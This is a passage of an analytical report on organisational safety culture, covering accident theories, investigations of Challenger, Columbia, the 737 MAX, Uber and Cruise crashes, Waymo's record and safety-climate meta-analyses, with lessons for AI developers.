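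Perrow applied the label "normal accident" more narrowly than many people who borrow it. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed the Bhopal chemical leak, *Challenger* and Chernobyl on serious managerial failures and did not count them as normal accidents. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he reserved the term for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe". A disaster at a careless AI company would therefore do little to support his theory. Perrow was not always consistent about this, since he denies in the same essay that Fukushima was a normal accident but uses it in the abstract of *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* as an example of what normal accidents lead to.

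His theory is also hard to test. He sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, but Leveson and colleagues point out that this ranking doesn't match accident records well. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are classed as complex and tightly coupled but have very good safety records, while mining ranks relatively low and has killed a great many people. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some industries' complexity from how often they had accidents. If he did, the argument is circular, which is also a weakness of "deficient safety culture" as an explanation of Chernobyl.

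According to Leveson and colleagues, the high-reliability researchers made a related mistake when they cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people ran safely. Its designers had deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This is encouraging for AI because designers can partly choose how tightly a system is coupled. The company with the two agents could have made the second one wait an hour or ask before acting.

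### Sagan's test: nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan contrasted the two theories in a 1993 book. In his summary, which UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) quotes, high-reliability theorists believed that "extremely safe operations are possible" with the right organisation and management, while normal accident theorists believed that serious accidents in complex high-technology systems "are inevitable".

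American nuclear weapons were a good test of high reliability theory against Perrow's. The system was complex and tightly coupled but had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, so it seemed to be a success for high reliability. If high reliability was the reason, formerly secret records should show an organisation that caught its errors early and learned from them. Perrow's theory implied that the records would contain many narrow escapes.

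Sagan's *The limits of safety* describes close calls with nuclear weapons. Bombers carrying them had got lost and flown into the Soviet warning network, and Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) discusses another case from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nobody cancelled a test flight of an Atlas missile that had been scheduled before the crisis, and the missile flew out over the Pacific. Fortunately, the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit to detect it.

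Sagan sided mainly with Perrow. His conference paper *Limits of safety* gave three reasons why such organisations face severe limits on safety. First, extra safety devices often introduce hidden faults that disable several of them together. Second, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. Third, people inside the organisation have their own interests, which restrict what it learns from accidents and near misses. The third reason is less about technology than Perrow's theory, and it applies easily to AI, where a team that reports a near miss may delay its own product and embarrass its manager.

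Leveson and colleagues do not think Sagan settled the argument, because someone could read the same near misses as evidence of luck or of a system with robust defences. To decide, one would need to know how many independent safeguards were still working in each incident. But Sagan did weaken the inference from a clean record to a safe organisation, which the Berkeley group had relied on to choose its cases.

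### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Vaughan studied how people who are trying to be careful come to accept a danger. Her main case was the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. In the years before the accident, engineers found that some rings had eroded in flight, and they recorded it openly. But the shuttle returned every time, so the organisation gradually came to expect erosion instead of treating it as a warning. A second ring behind the first also reassured the people who decided on launches, even though the failure of the first ring could cause the second to fail.

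On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the cold might stop the O-rings in the booster rockets from sealing. The launch had already slipped several times. The engineers had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas earlier in the programme someone would have had to show that it was safe. They could point to a risk but could not prove that the seals would fail, and managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

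Barkett and colleagues stress that nobody acted in bad faith. In Vaughan's account, the managers were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and nobody deliberately put the schedule ahead of lives. If so, replacing them with more conscientious people would have changed little.

Barkett and colleagues call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is slightly too harsh, since 24 safe flights do show that the shuttle's chance of disaster on each flight was not very high, though they show very little else. If one flight in 20 were fatal, a run of 24 safe ones would still happen about 29% of the time.

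They list success as one of four mechanisms, along with pressure to produce, the loss of information between departments (which Vaughan called structural secrecy), and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. They find all four in AI. For example, developers treat a harmless release as proof that the model and the tests were good, and a red team may document a problem without any power to change the outcome. If the theory is right, AI companies will loosen their standards in small steps, mostly after releases that went well, while keeping their paperwork in order.

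Companies also revise their standards when they are sensibly learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", but they propose a way to distinguish learning from drift. A company that is learning should change its safety policy when it gets new information about safety, whereas a drifting company's changes should follow what competitors do and make the wording more permissive. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, which it justified by pointing to competitors, looks like drift on this test. One revision is weak evidence, though, and a company can also drop a promise because it found the promise badly designed. The test needs many revisions from several companies, and Barkett and colleagues have not yet carried it out.

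### Safety as control

Leveson thinks that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers confused safety with reliability, which only means that each part does what its specification requires. When the legs of the *Mars Polar Lander* unfolded during its descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines had all worked.

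Leveson's alternative is to treat safety as a problem of control, using a method she calls STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and identify the conditions that must always hold to prevent them ("safety constraints"). Then they map everyone and everything that helps enforce each constraint, from software up through managers to regulators. For each of these controllers, they ask what it can do, what feedback it gets, and what picture of the system it acts on.

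A company might set the constraint that no agent may change customers' data without approval. A monitor counts violations, and the head of product checks the count each week. In March an engineer connects the agents to a new database tool that the monitor does not cover, and the count falls to zero. The head of product sees this as good news and gives the agents wider permissions. Nobody has broken a rule, but her understanding of the system she controls is now wrong. An analyst who had mapped the feedback beforehand could have spotted the gap when the tool was added.

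For AI, this approach implies that a new committee or filter helps only if it closes a gap in how the whole system is controlled. Kroll and colleagues think this resolves the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability school over whether extra controls add safety or just complexity. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

The method can also give surprising results about management. Leveson and colleagues used it to model NASA's plans to return people to the Moon. They found that pushing to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2%, because rushed work had to be redone, and seriously damaged safety. This result comes from a simulation, so it depends on the modellers' assumptions about rework. Kroll and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well STAMP will suit AI, where a system's behaviour comes from training rather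 than written specifications. A very detailed analysis may also persuade people that a system is safe because it passed.

### Attempts to apply the theories to AI

Dietterich took up the high-reliability principles in 2018. He cited the US Navy as a precedent. According to the writer Paul Scharre, the Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner. The Aegis is an autonomous ship-defence system, so this case is closer to AI than most of the older ones. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor the people around them for complacency, over-confidence and hubris, and to be able to halt operations when they detected it. The idea follows from the principles, but operators would soon switch off such a system if its false alarm rate were like that of the South Wales cameras. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment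 Research* (2026) draws on the same principles to support stricter standards of evidence among researchers.

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, focuses on safety culture and argues that audits and standards are useful only where people care about safety, and otherwise turn into box-ticking. He sees several obstacles to building a safety culture in AI. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the risks, and people in AI do not agree about them. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas most of the harm from AI would come later and fall on people other than its developers. The field also took its habits from academia, where few people worry about the effects of their work, and from start-ups, which like to move fast.

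In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues drew on all these theories and a wide range of disasters to set out six "unlearned lessons".

| Lesson | An earlier failure | The same thing in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Operators and regulators discounted incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Business pressure led Boeing to cut back safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
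| Permanent rush | A test at Chernobyl slipped into the night so that factories could meet their quotas | Trial versions become infrastructure before they are stable |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test found a weakness, and staff changed the model's assumptions | Findings about harm go to lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's parts interacted in ways that nobody had intended | Companies leave safety to filters and certified models |
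| "Kick the can" | Air France 447's pilots took the blame for a failure they shared with the automation | A nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's bad advice |

The parallels are easy to recognise, which is a strength of the list but also a weakness, because all the earlier cases went wrong, while many companies rush and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster.

Kroll and colleagues are cautious about remedies. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warned that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Even good documentation can become a ritual if nobody uses it to make decisions. If they are right, an AI company cannot acquire the carrier's habits through a training course, and tests of such a course are likely to give different results in different organisations.

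### Do the lessons transfer?

The best argument against copying high-reliability organisations is that they work under conditions AI developers lack, as their admirers' own descriptions show. La Porte described organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects" of their work and relatively stable technical processes. Leveson and colleagues note that aircraft carriers changed in only a few major ways in about 75 years, and that in peacetime a captain loses little by cancelling flights in bad weather. Rochlin and colleagues called flight operations the least stable environment they had studied, which is compatible with stable technology because conditions at sea can change by the minute while the technology stays the same for decades. AI developers understand their models poorly, replace them within months and lose money when they wait.

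They also get much less feedback than a carrier's crew, which finds out about a bad landing at once. Suppose a company releases ten models a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a severe accident. The company has about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without one. Halving each model's risk would raise that chance to about 95%, and staff could work for years without learning whether the improvement was real.

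Borrowing procedures that do not fit the work can also cause the normalisation of deviance they were meant to prevent. Staff who have to complete a pointless checklist learn to skip it, and when nothing bad follows, they start to skip the useful ones too.

Some of the practices, however, do not depend on stable technology. People can report a strange result before anyone understands it, and such reports are probably more necessary when the technology is new. An independent team can challenge a safety claim about a week-old model, and someone with the authority to stop a release can do so before the science of AI is settled.

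Kroll and colleagues give a good example from software, which also changes constantly. Large internet companies practise site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the company delays new launches. Because managers have already agreed to this rule, engineers don't have to argue for each delay. Managers can usually overrule it, but the culture discourages them from doing so, and they have to account for it afterwards.

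The reply is right but incomplete. An error budget works because outages are frequent and easy to count. No company can run a budget of severe accidents, and one that uses near misses instead has to decide what counts as a near miss. With AI that is often unclear, as Barkett and colleagues admit, because odd behaviour may be a warning or just how the model behaves. Independent challenge is difficult for a different reason, since most people who know enough to challenge a frontier developer gained that knowledge by working for one.

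Whether everyone should have the authority to stop an operation depends on whether stopping is safe. Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor can safely abort a landing on an aircraft carrier because the aircraft flies round again over an empty sea. At busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Holding back an unreleased AI model is closer to the carrier case, setting aside Anthropic's argument that a less careful competitor may go ahead. But halting an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records can be dangerous, as at the airport, so the company has to design a safe way to stop the agent before it gives everyone the power to do so.

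So the case for transfer is strongest for reporting and for the power to delay a release, and weaker for anything that relies on long practice with the same equipment. This is a judgement about which mechanisms could work in an AI company. The theories are little help in estimating how much difference those mechanisms would make. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash means that Perrow was right, or whether the long fall in crashes means that his opponents were. The theories explain why, at the two invented companies with identical monitors, one staff might act on 95% of the flags and the other on 50%. They would explain 90% and 85% equally well, but the gap between the companies would then be fewer than five unhandled events a year instead of about 40.

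## Accident investigations, from spacecraft to self-driving cars

After a serious accident, investigators can see parts of an organisation that outsiders normally cannot. They read internal messages, watch video from inside the vehicle and question staff, sometimes under oath. Their findings are probably the most detailed evidence on how organisations let safeguards fail. But investigators rarely examine organisations where nothing has gone wrong.

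### *Columbia* and the 737 MAX

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) suspected early on that the accident was not a random event, and it broadened its mandate to cover NASA's history, budgets and culture, according to the executive summary that Spaceflight Now reproduced.

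Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights. According to The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault*, the board found that managers had come to see the strikes as an acceptable abnormality, and that this contributed to their lack of interest in having spy satellites photograph the damaged shuttle. Vaughan found the same pattern in the history of *Challenger*'s O-rings.

The board also found that NASA's safety practice did not match its description of itself. In its first briefings, NASA described an organisation where any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's final report, concludes that this picture "did not reflect reality", because safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

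The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board as writing that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". The evidence for the foam is stronger, though. In July 2003 engineers fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and knocked out a hole about 40 centimetres across. No such experiment could test whether better management would have prevented the accident. NASA had also completed 87 missions between *Challenger* and *Columbia*, so whatever was wrong with its management still allowed many safe flights.

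Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that the software's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version had important differences that nobody explained to pilots.

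The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The records included a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The committee also found a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure.

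Congress then ordered a separate review of Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews, the expert panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Staff were unsure how to report concerns, and some doubted they could do so without retaliation.

This panel was unusual because it examined the culture itself rather than one particular accident. It had been at work for most of a year when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. The panel therefore came closer than most inquiries to studying a culture before the accident it might explain. Still, Congress picked Boeing because of the two crashes, and the panel did not conduct the same interviews at Airbus.

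### SUBSAFE

According to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, NASA was studying the US Navy's successful submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shortly before the loss of *Columbia*.

The US Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the parts that bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Builders must provide documents proving that each part is made of the right material and properly fitted. The people responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement on their own, and a separate office checks compliance.

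Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the US Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The Navy has never lost a submarine that was certified under SUBSAFE.

The comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because the rate of losses was already falling. Between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines (*Cochino* in 1949, *Stickleback* in 1958 and *Thresher*), or about one every six years. Even at that lower rate, it would have lost about ten more by now, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement.

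The submarine *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Reflections on safety* leaves it out of SUBSAFE's record because the Navy had not certified it, and attributes the lack of certification to schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new safety culture. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging whether certified submarines are safe, but it should count when judging whether creating SUBSAFE made the Navy safer, because a safety programme that gives way to the schedule has failed. Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank, so certification might not have saved it. Counting it would give one loss in over 60 years, which is still a very good record.

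SUBSAFE is the best evidence here that deliberate change works, but the Navy changed a lot at once. It improved pipe joints and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks, and over the same decades it replaced its diesel submarines with nuclear ones. The record supports the changes as a whole but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from culture.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

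The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began with the software and worked outwards. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last few seconds:

1. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times. At each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as something new and could not work out that she was crossing. It also had no way to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.
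2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second. Engineers had built in this delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake violently for no reason.
3. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limit that its designers had set. They had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a blow, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit her at 39 mph.

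The design relied on the employee to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB worked out from sight lines and braking tests that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough. Its formal "probable cause" is her failure to watch the road.

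The investigators then asked why Uber had depended on the operator's attention. They wrote that research on people who monitor automated systems consistently shows that "humans are very poor at this task", and that people get worse at it as the automation improves. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a competitor, used two people per car.

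Uber also had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers on video breaking the ban on phones, and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed the video of this driver, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The engineers set it up this way because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Once Uber and Volvo made it a priority, they solved both problems, and by December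 2018 the two systems were running together.

The NTSB found that the unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did the safety manager's job, without experience in it. The unit therefore lacked most of what the aviation industry calls a safety management system: policies that assign responsibility, a method for finding and reducing risks, regular checks that the method works, and training. The investigators concluded that the unit's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against inattention were all "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

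The further the NTSB moved from the car, the less it could test. The right-hand column below gives the basis for each judgement.

| What could have been different | Would it have prevented the death? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software of September 2018 | Yes, by braking more than four seconds earlier | Uber's simulation |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Probably | Volvo's simulations and an outside track test |
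| An attentive driver | Probably | Sight lines and braking tests |
| A second employee in the car | Plausibly | Judgement |
| Regular review of the video | Plausibly | Judgement, and the 18 drivers already caught |
| A safety manager and a safety plan | Nobody can tell | Judgement |

Most of the failings the NTSB attributed to culture were missing posts, plans and checks, which are matters of organisational design. But it also had one piece of evidence about habits that was independent of the crash. Uber's policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after any accident, yet this driver had never taken one, even on the night of the crash. The NTSB ruled out driver impairment as a factor, so the missed tests did not cause the crash, but they show how the unit treated its own safety rules. This evidence partly avoids the circularity in the Chernobyl diagnosis.

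After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, created an independent safety department, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It also rewrote the software and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at 25 mph. Nobody could tell which of these changes made the cars safer, and the short route and low speed would have reduced the risk on their own.

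### Cruise: the crash and the briefings

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned two outside investigations and published both with a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials about it.

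Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it either. But an alert human driver, it wrote, would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on, as the car did when it dragged her. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for detecting collisions picked up only her raised leg, and the software misjudged where she was. It registered a collision with the side of the car, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software failed to identify the lane correctly because of a map error. The car set off again and reached 7.7 mph. The software never detected that someone was underneath, and the car stopped only because a difference in wheel speeds was classed as a fault.

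Someone at Cruise had approved the rule about pulling over, and someone had mislabelled the map. The obvious organisational question about the crash is whether a better-run company would have caught either mistake. Neither firm looked into this, and both placed Cruise's wider safety processes outside the scope of their work.

Quinn Emanuel instead investigated what Cruise did the following day. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that morning, and it appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from one preparatory meeting. Yet the chief legal officer and the vice-president for government affairs went into briefings without knowing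 about it.

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video and let them ask questions. In three of the meetings, the internet connection probably prevented them from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They continued into the afternoon to show journalists a shorter clip that left out the dragging. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. The company relied mainly on a paralegal for its reports to the federal road safety agency, and the first two omitted the dragging.

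Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving the agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A company may accept a charge like this to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove that the lawyers were wrong. Still, the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, so its finding on intent, the most serious point, deserves less weight than the same finding from the NTSB would.

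Although Cruise's conduct that day could not have caused the crash, it could have contributed to a later one. Cruise kept its driverless service running until California suspended its permit on 24 October, and it did not recall the software on 950 vehicles to correct their response to collisions until November. A regulator that had understood the dragging on the first morning could have acted three weeks sooner.

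### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is the natural comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. For all crashes with injuries, Waymo's estimate is 841 fewer (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

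The 95% reduction equals 55 crashes avoided, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo had about three. With a count that small, chance can shift the percentage noticeably. One crash would have made it 98% and seven would have made it 88%, though all three figures would be excellent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

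Much less is public about how Waymo is run. Waymo says its system undergoes "a rigorous safety review" in addition to the crash data, and in 2020 it published an account of how it decides that new software is ready, which includes checks on the hardware, the driving and the operations. These are the company's descriptions of itself, like NASA's first briefings to the *Columbia* board.

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
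|---|---|---|---|
| In the driver's seat | One employee | Nobody | Nobody |
| Autonomous service | Testing, no passengers | Paid rides | Paid rides |
| Main account of the organisation | NTSB | Law firm hired by Cruise and its parent | Waymo |
| Main evidence on safety | One fatal crash | One severe crash in about 5 million miles | Crash rates over 271 million miles |

Waymo's better record in the table could be due to greater care, but Waymo also had several more years to develop its technology, newer sensors and the backing of one of the richest companies in the world. Any of these could explain the record, and some could also explain a better safety culture, if Waymo has one. Money is a confounder here, as it is in comparisons of frontier developers.

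The table also mixes different kinds of evidence on safety. By Waymo's own benchmark, average human drivers have one crash with serious injuries about every 4.7 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles when its car dragged the pedestrian, so human drivers would have had about one such crash over the same distance, assuming Cruise's streets were about as dangerous as Waymo's. That single crash therefore cannot show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. A rising number of crashes also doesn't necessarily mean that a company's cars are becoming less safe. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

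A fairer comparison would hold the technology fixed. If two companies ran the same cars and software in the same city, one supervising them as Uber did in 2018 and the other as Uber did in 2019, any difference in crashes would be hard to attribute to the technology.

### Hindsight and the missing comparisons

Accident investigations are most useful when they trace how a particular safeguard failed. No survey or published framework would have revealed Uber's unwatched video or the message that a Cruise engineer posted at 3:45 a.m. The Tempe crash alone is nearly enough to support the modest claim that organisation affects whether technical safeguards work, because Uber had a working camera pointed at a distracted driver and nobody was watching the video.

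Investigators also know the outcome, which makes earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The tablet did make note-taking easier, and a manager in late 2017 could have thought it sensible to do without the second employee, even though that decision looks reckless after a death.

Kroll and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that, in the disasters they reviewed, people knew about the hazards beforehand and their organisations failed to act. A warning written before an accident cannot be a product of hindsight. The Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor three years before the first crash. Five days before Herzberg's death, Uber manager Robbie Miller emailed executives to warn that the test cars were regularly in accidents and that some drivers lacked proper training, the news site The Information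 later reported.

These warnings show that someone could have known of the danger, but not that a reasonable manager should have singled them out. Large engineering organisations produce thousands of worried emails, most about things that never go wrong, and investigators search for the ones that came true. The 18 drivers Uber had already caught on their phones are stronger evidence than any single email, because they show that the safeguard that failed in Tempe had failed repeatedly before.

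Even when investigators document faults well, their evidence suffers from selection bias. If three-quarters of all companies testing risky technology had no safety manager, and having one made no difference, investigators who examined four accidents would expect to find the post missing in three of them. About a third of the time, they would find it missing in all four. Either result would seem to link accidents to the missing post. To learn whether safety managers help, someone has to count the companies that have none and have had no accident, and accident investigators have no reason to visit those.

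The NTSB's recommendations would have partly supplied that count. In 2019, developers could voluntarily send the federal road safety agency an assessment of their own safety, and the agency published no evaluations of the assessments it received. The NTSB asked it to require assessments from everyone testing on public roads and to evaluate them continuously. Those records would have shown which companies shared Uber's weaknesses before anyone knew which of them would have a fatal crash.

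## Surveys of safety climate and later accidents

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who survey safety climate can question staff at every plant in an industry, including plants that will never have an accident, and then track later accidents. But the results depend on what staff notice and are willing to mention.

### How researchers measure climate

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed a 2010 survey of 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of those in operation. Staff rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Others covered whether the plant rewarded people for reporting safety issues and whether respondents were afraid to tell a supervisor about their own mistakes. The researchers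 kept 60 of the 110 statements and averaged the answers from each site.

Staff rated statements about their own responsibility for safety at an average of 6.5 out of 7, and these scores had little connection with how the plants performed. They rated management's commitment to safety lower, at 5.1. People tend to rate their own attitudes generously, so questions about the employer are more informative.

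An average is also misleading if colleagues disagree. Suppose two teams of five people answer a question on a five-point scale. One team answers 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and the other 2, 3, 5, 5, 5. Both average 4, but only the first has anything like a shared view. A common index of agreement compares the variance of the answers, *s*², with the variance of 2 that random answers would have on this scale:

agreement = 1 − *s*²/2

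The first team scores 0.75 and the second scores 0. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) generally wanted a score of at least 0.70 before treating individual answers as the climate of a group.

Morrow's team used a different test of agreement, and the plant averages passed it. But their statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between plants, and the rest was between colleagues at the same plant. Averaging over about 46 people per site removed most of this noise. With a dozen people per site, noise would have made up more than half of the variation between the averages. An AI company that surveys small teams would have the same problem.

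### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Researchers usually report the link between safety climate and accidents as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with better climates tend to have fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is 4% for a correlation of −0.2 and 9% for −0.3. In both cases, at least 91% of the variation in accidents is associated with other factors.

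These percentages make the link sound weaker than it is. If both measures followed a bell curve and correlated at −0.3, a plant with a better safety climate than average would have about a 60% chance of a better accident record than average, compared with 50% if there were no link. This is only a rough guide because accident counts are skewed. Such odds could be useful to a regulator with hundreds of plants to inspect, but would be little help in deciding whether a particular plant is safe.

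### Three meta-analyses

In 2006 the psychologist Sharon Clarke published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. She found that safety climate correlated at about −0.33 with accidents after the survey, but only −0.22 with accidents before it. According to Morrow and colleagues, the first figure came from six studies and the second from 25. The stronger correlation with later accidents gave some support to the view that a good climate prevents accidents, since a cause has to come before its effect.

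Christian and colleagues drew on 90 studies and separated individual workers' views of safety climate from the views shared within a group. Group climate had a stronger correlation with accidents and injuries (−0.39) than individual views did (−0.14). It was also more strongly related to accidents and injuries than workers' personality, job satisfaction or knowledge of safety were. However, the group figure comes from 13 samples with a total of only 421 groups, and most of the 90 studies did not measure climate first and then record later accidents.

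In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues separated the studies by whether they measured climate at the individual or group level, and by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. They call group climate "organizational", whether the group is a team or a whole company.

| Meta-analysis | Climate | When the accidents happened | Samples | Correlation | Shared variance |
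|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Mixed | Before the survey | 25 | −0.22 | 5% |
| Clarke | Mixed | After the survey | 6 | −0.33 | 11% |
| Christian and colleagues | Individual | Mixed | 27 | −0.14 | 2% |
| Christian and colleagues | Group | Mixed | 13 | −0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | Individual | Before the survey | 32 | −0.16 | 3% |
| Beus and colleagues | Group | Before the survey | 10 | −0.29 | 8% |
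| Beus and colleagues | Group | After the survey | 11 | −0.24 | 6% |

When Beus's team looked only at groups, they found the reverse of Clarke's pattern. Past injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. The results may conflict because Clarke's data mixed individuals and groups. Beus's team found only one study that compared individuals' views with their later injuries. If Clarke's studies were similar, nearly all her individual results went into her figure for accidents before the survey. Individual results tend to be weak, so they would have lowered that figure.

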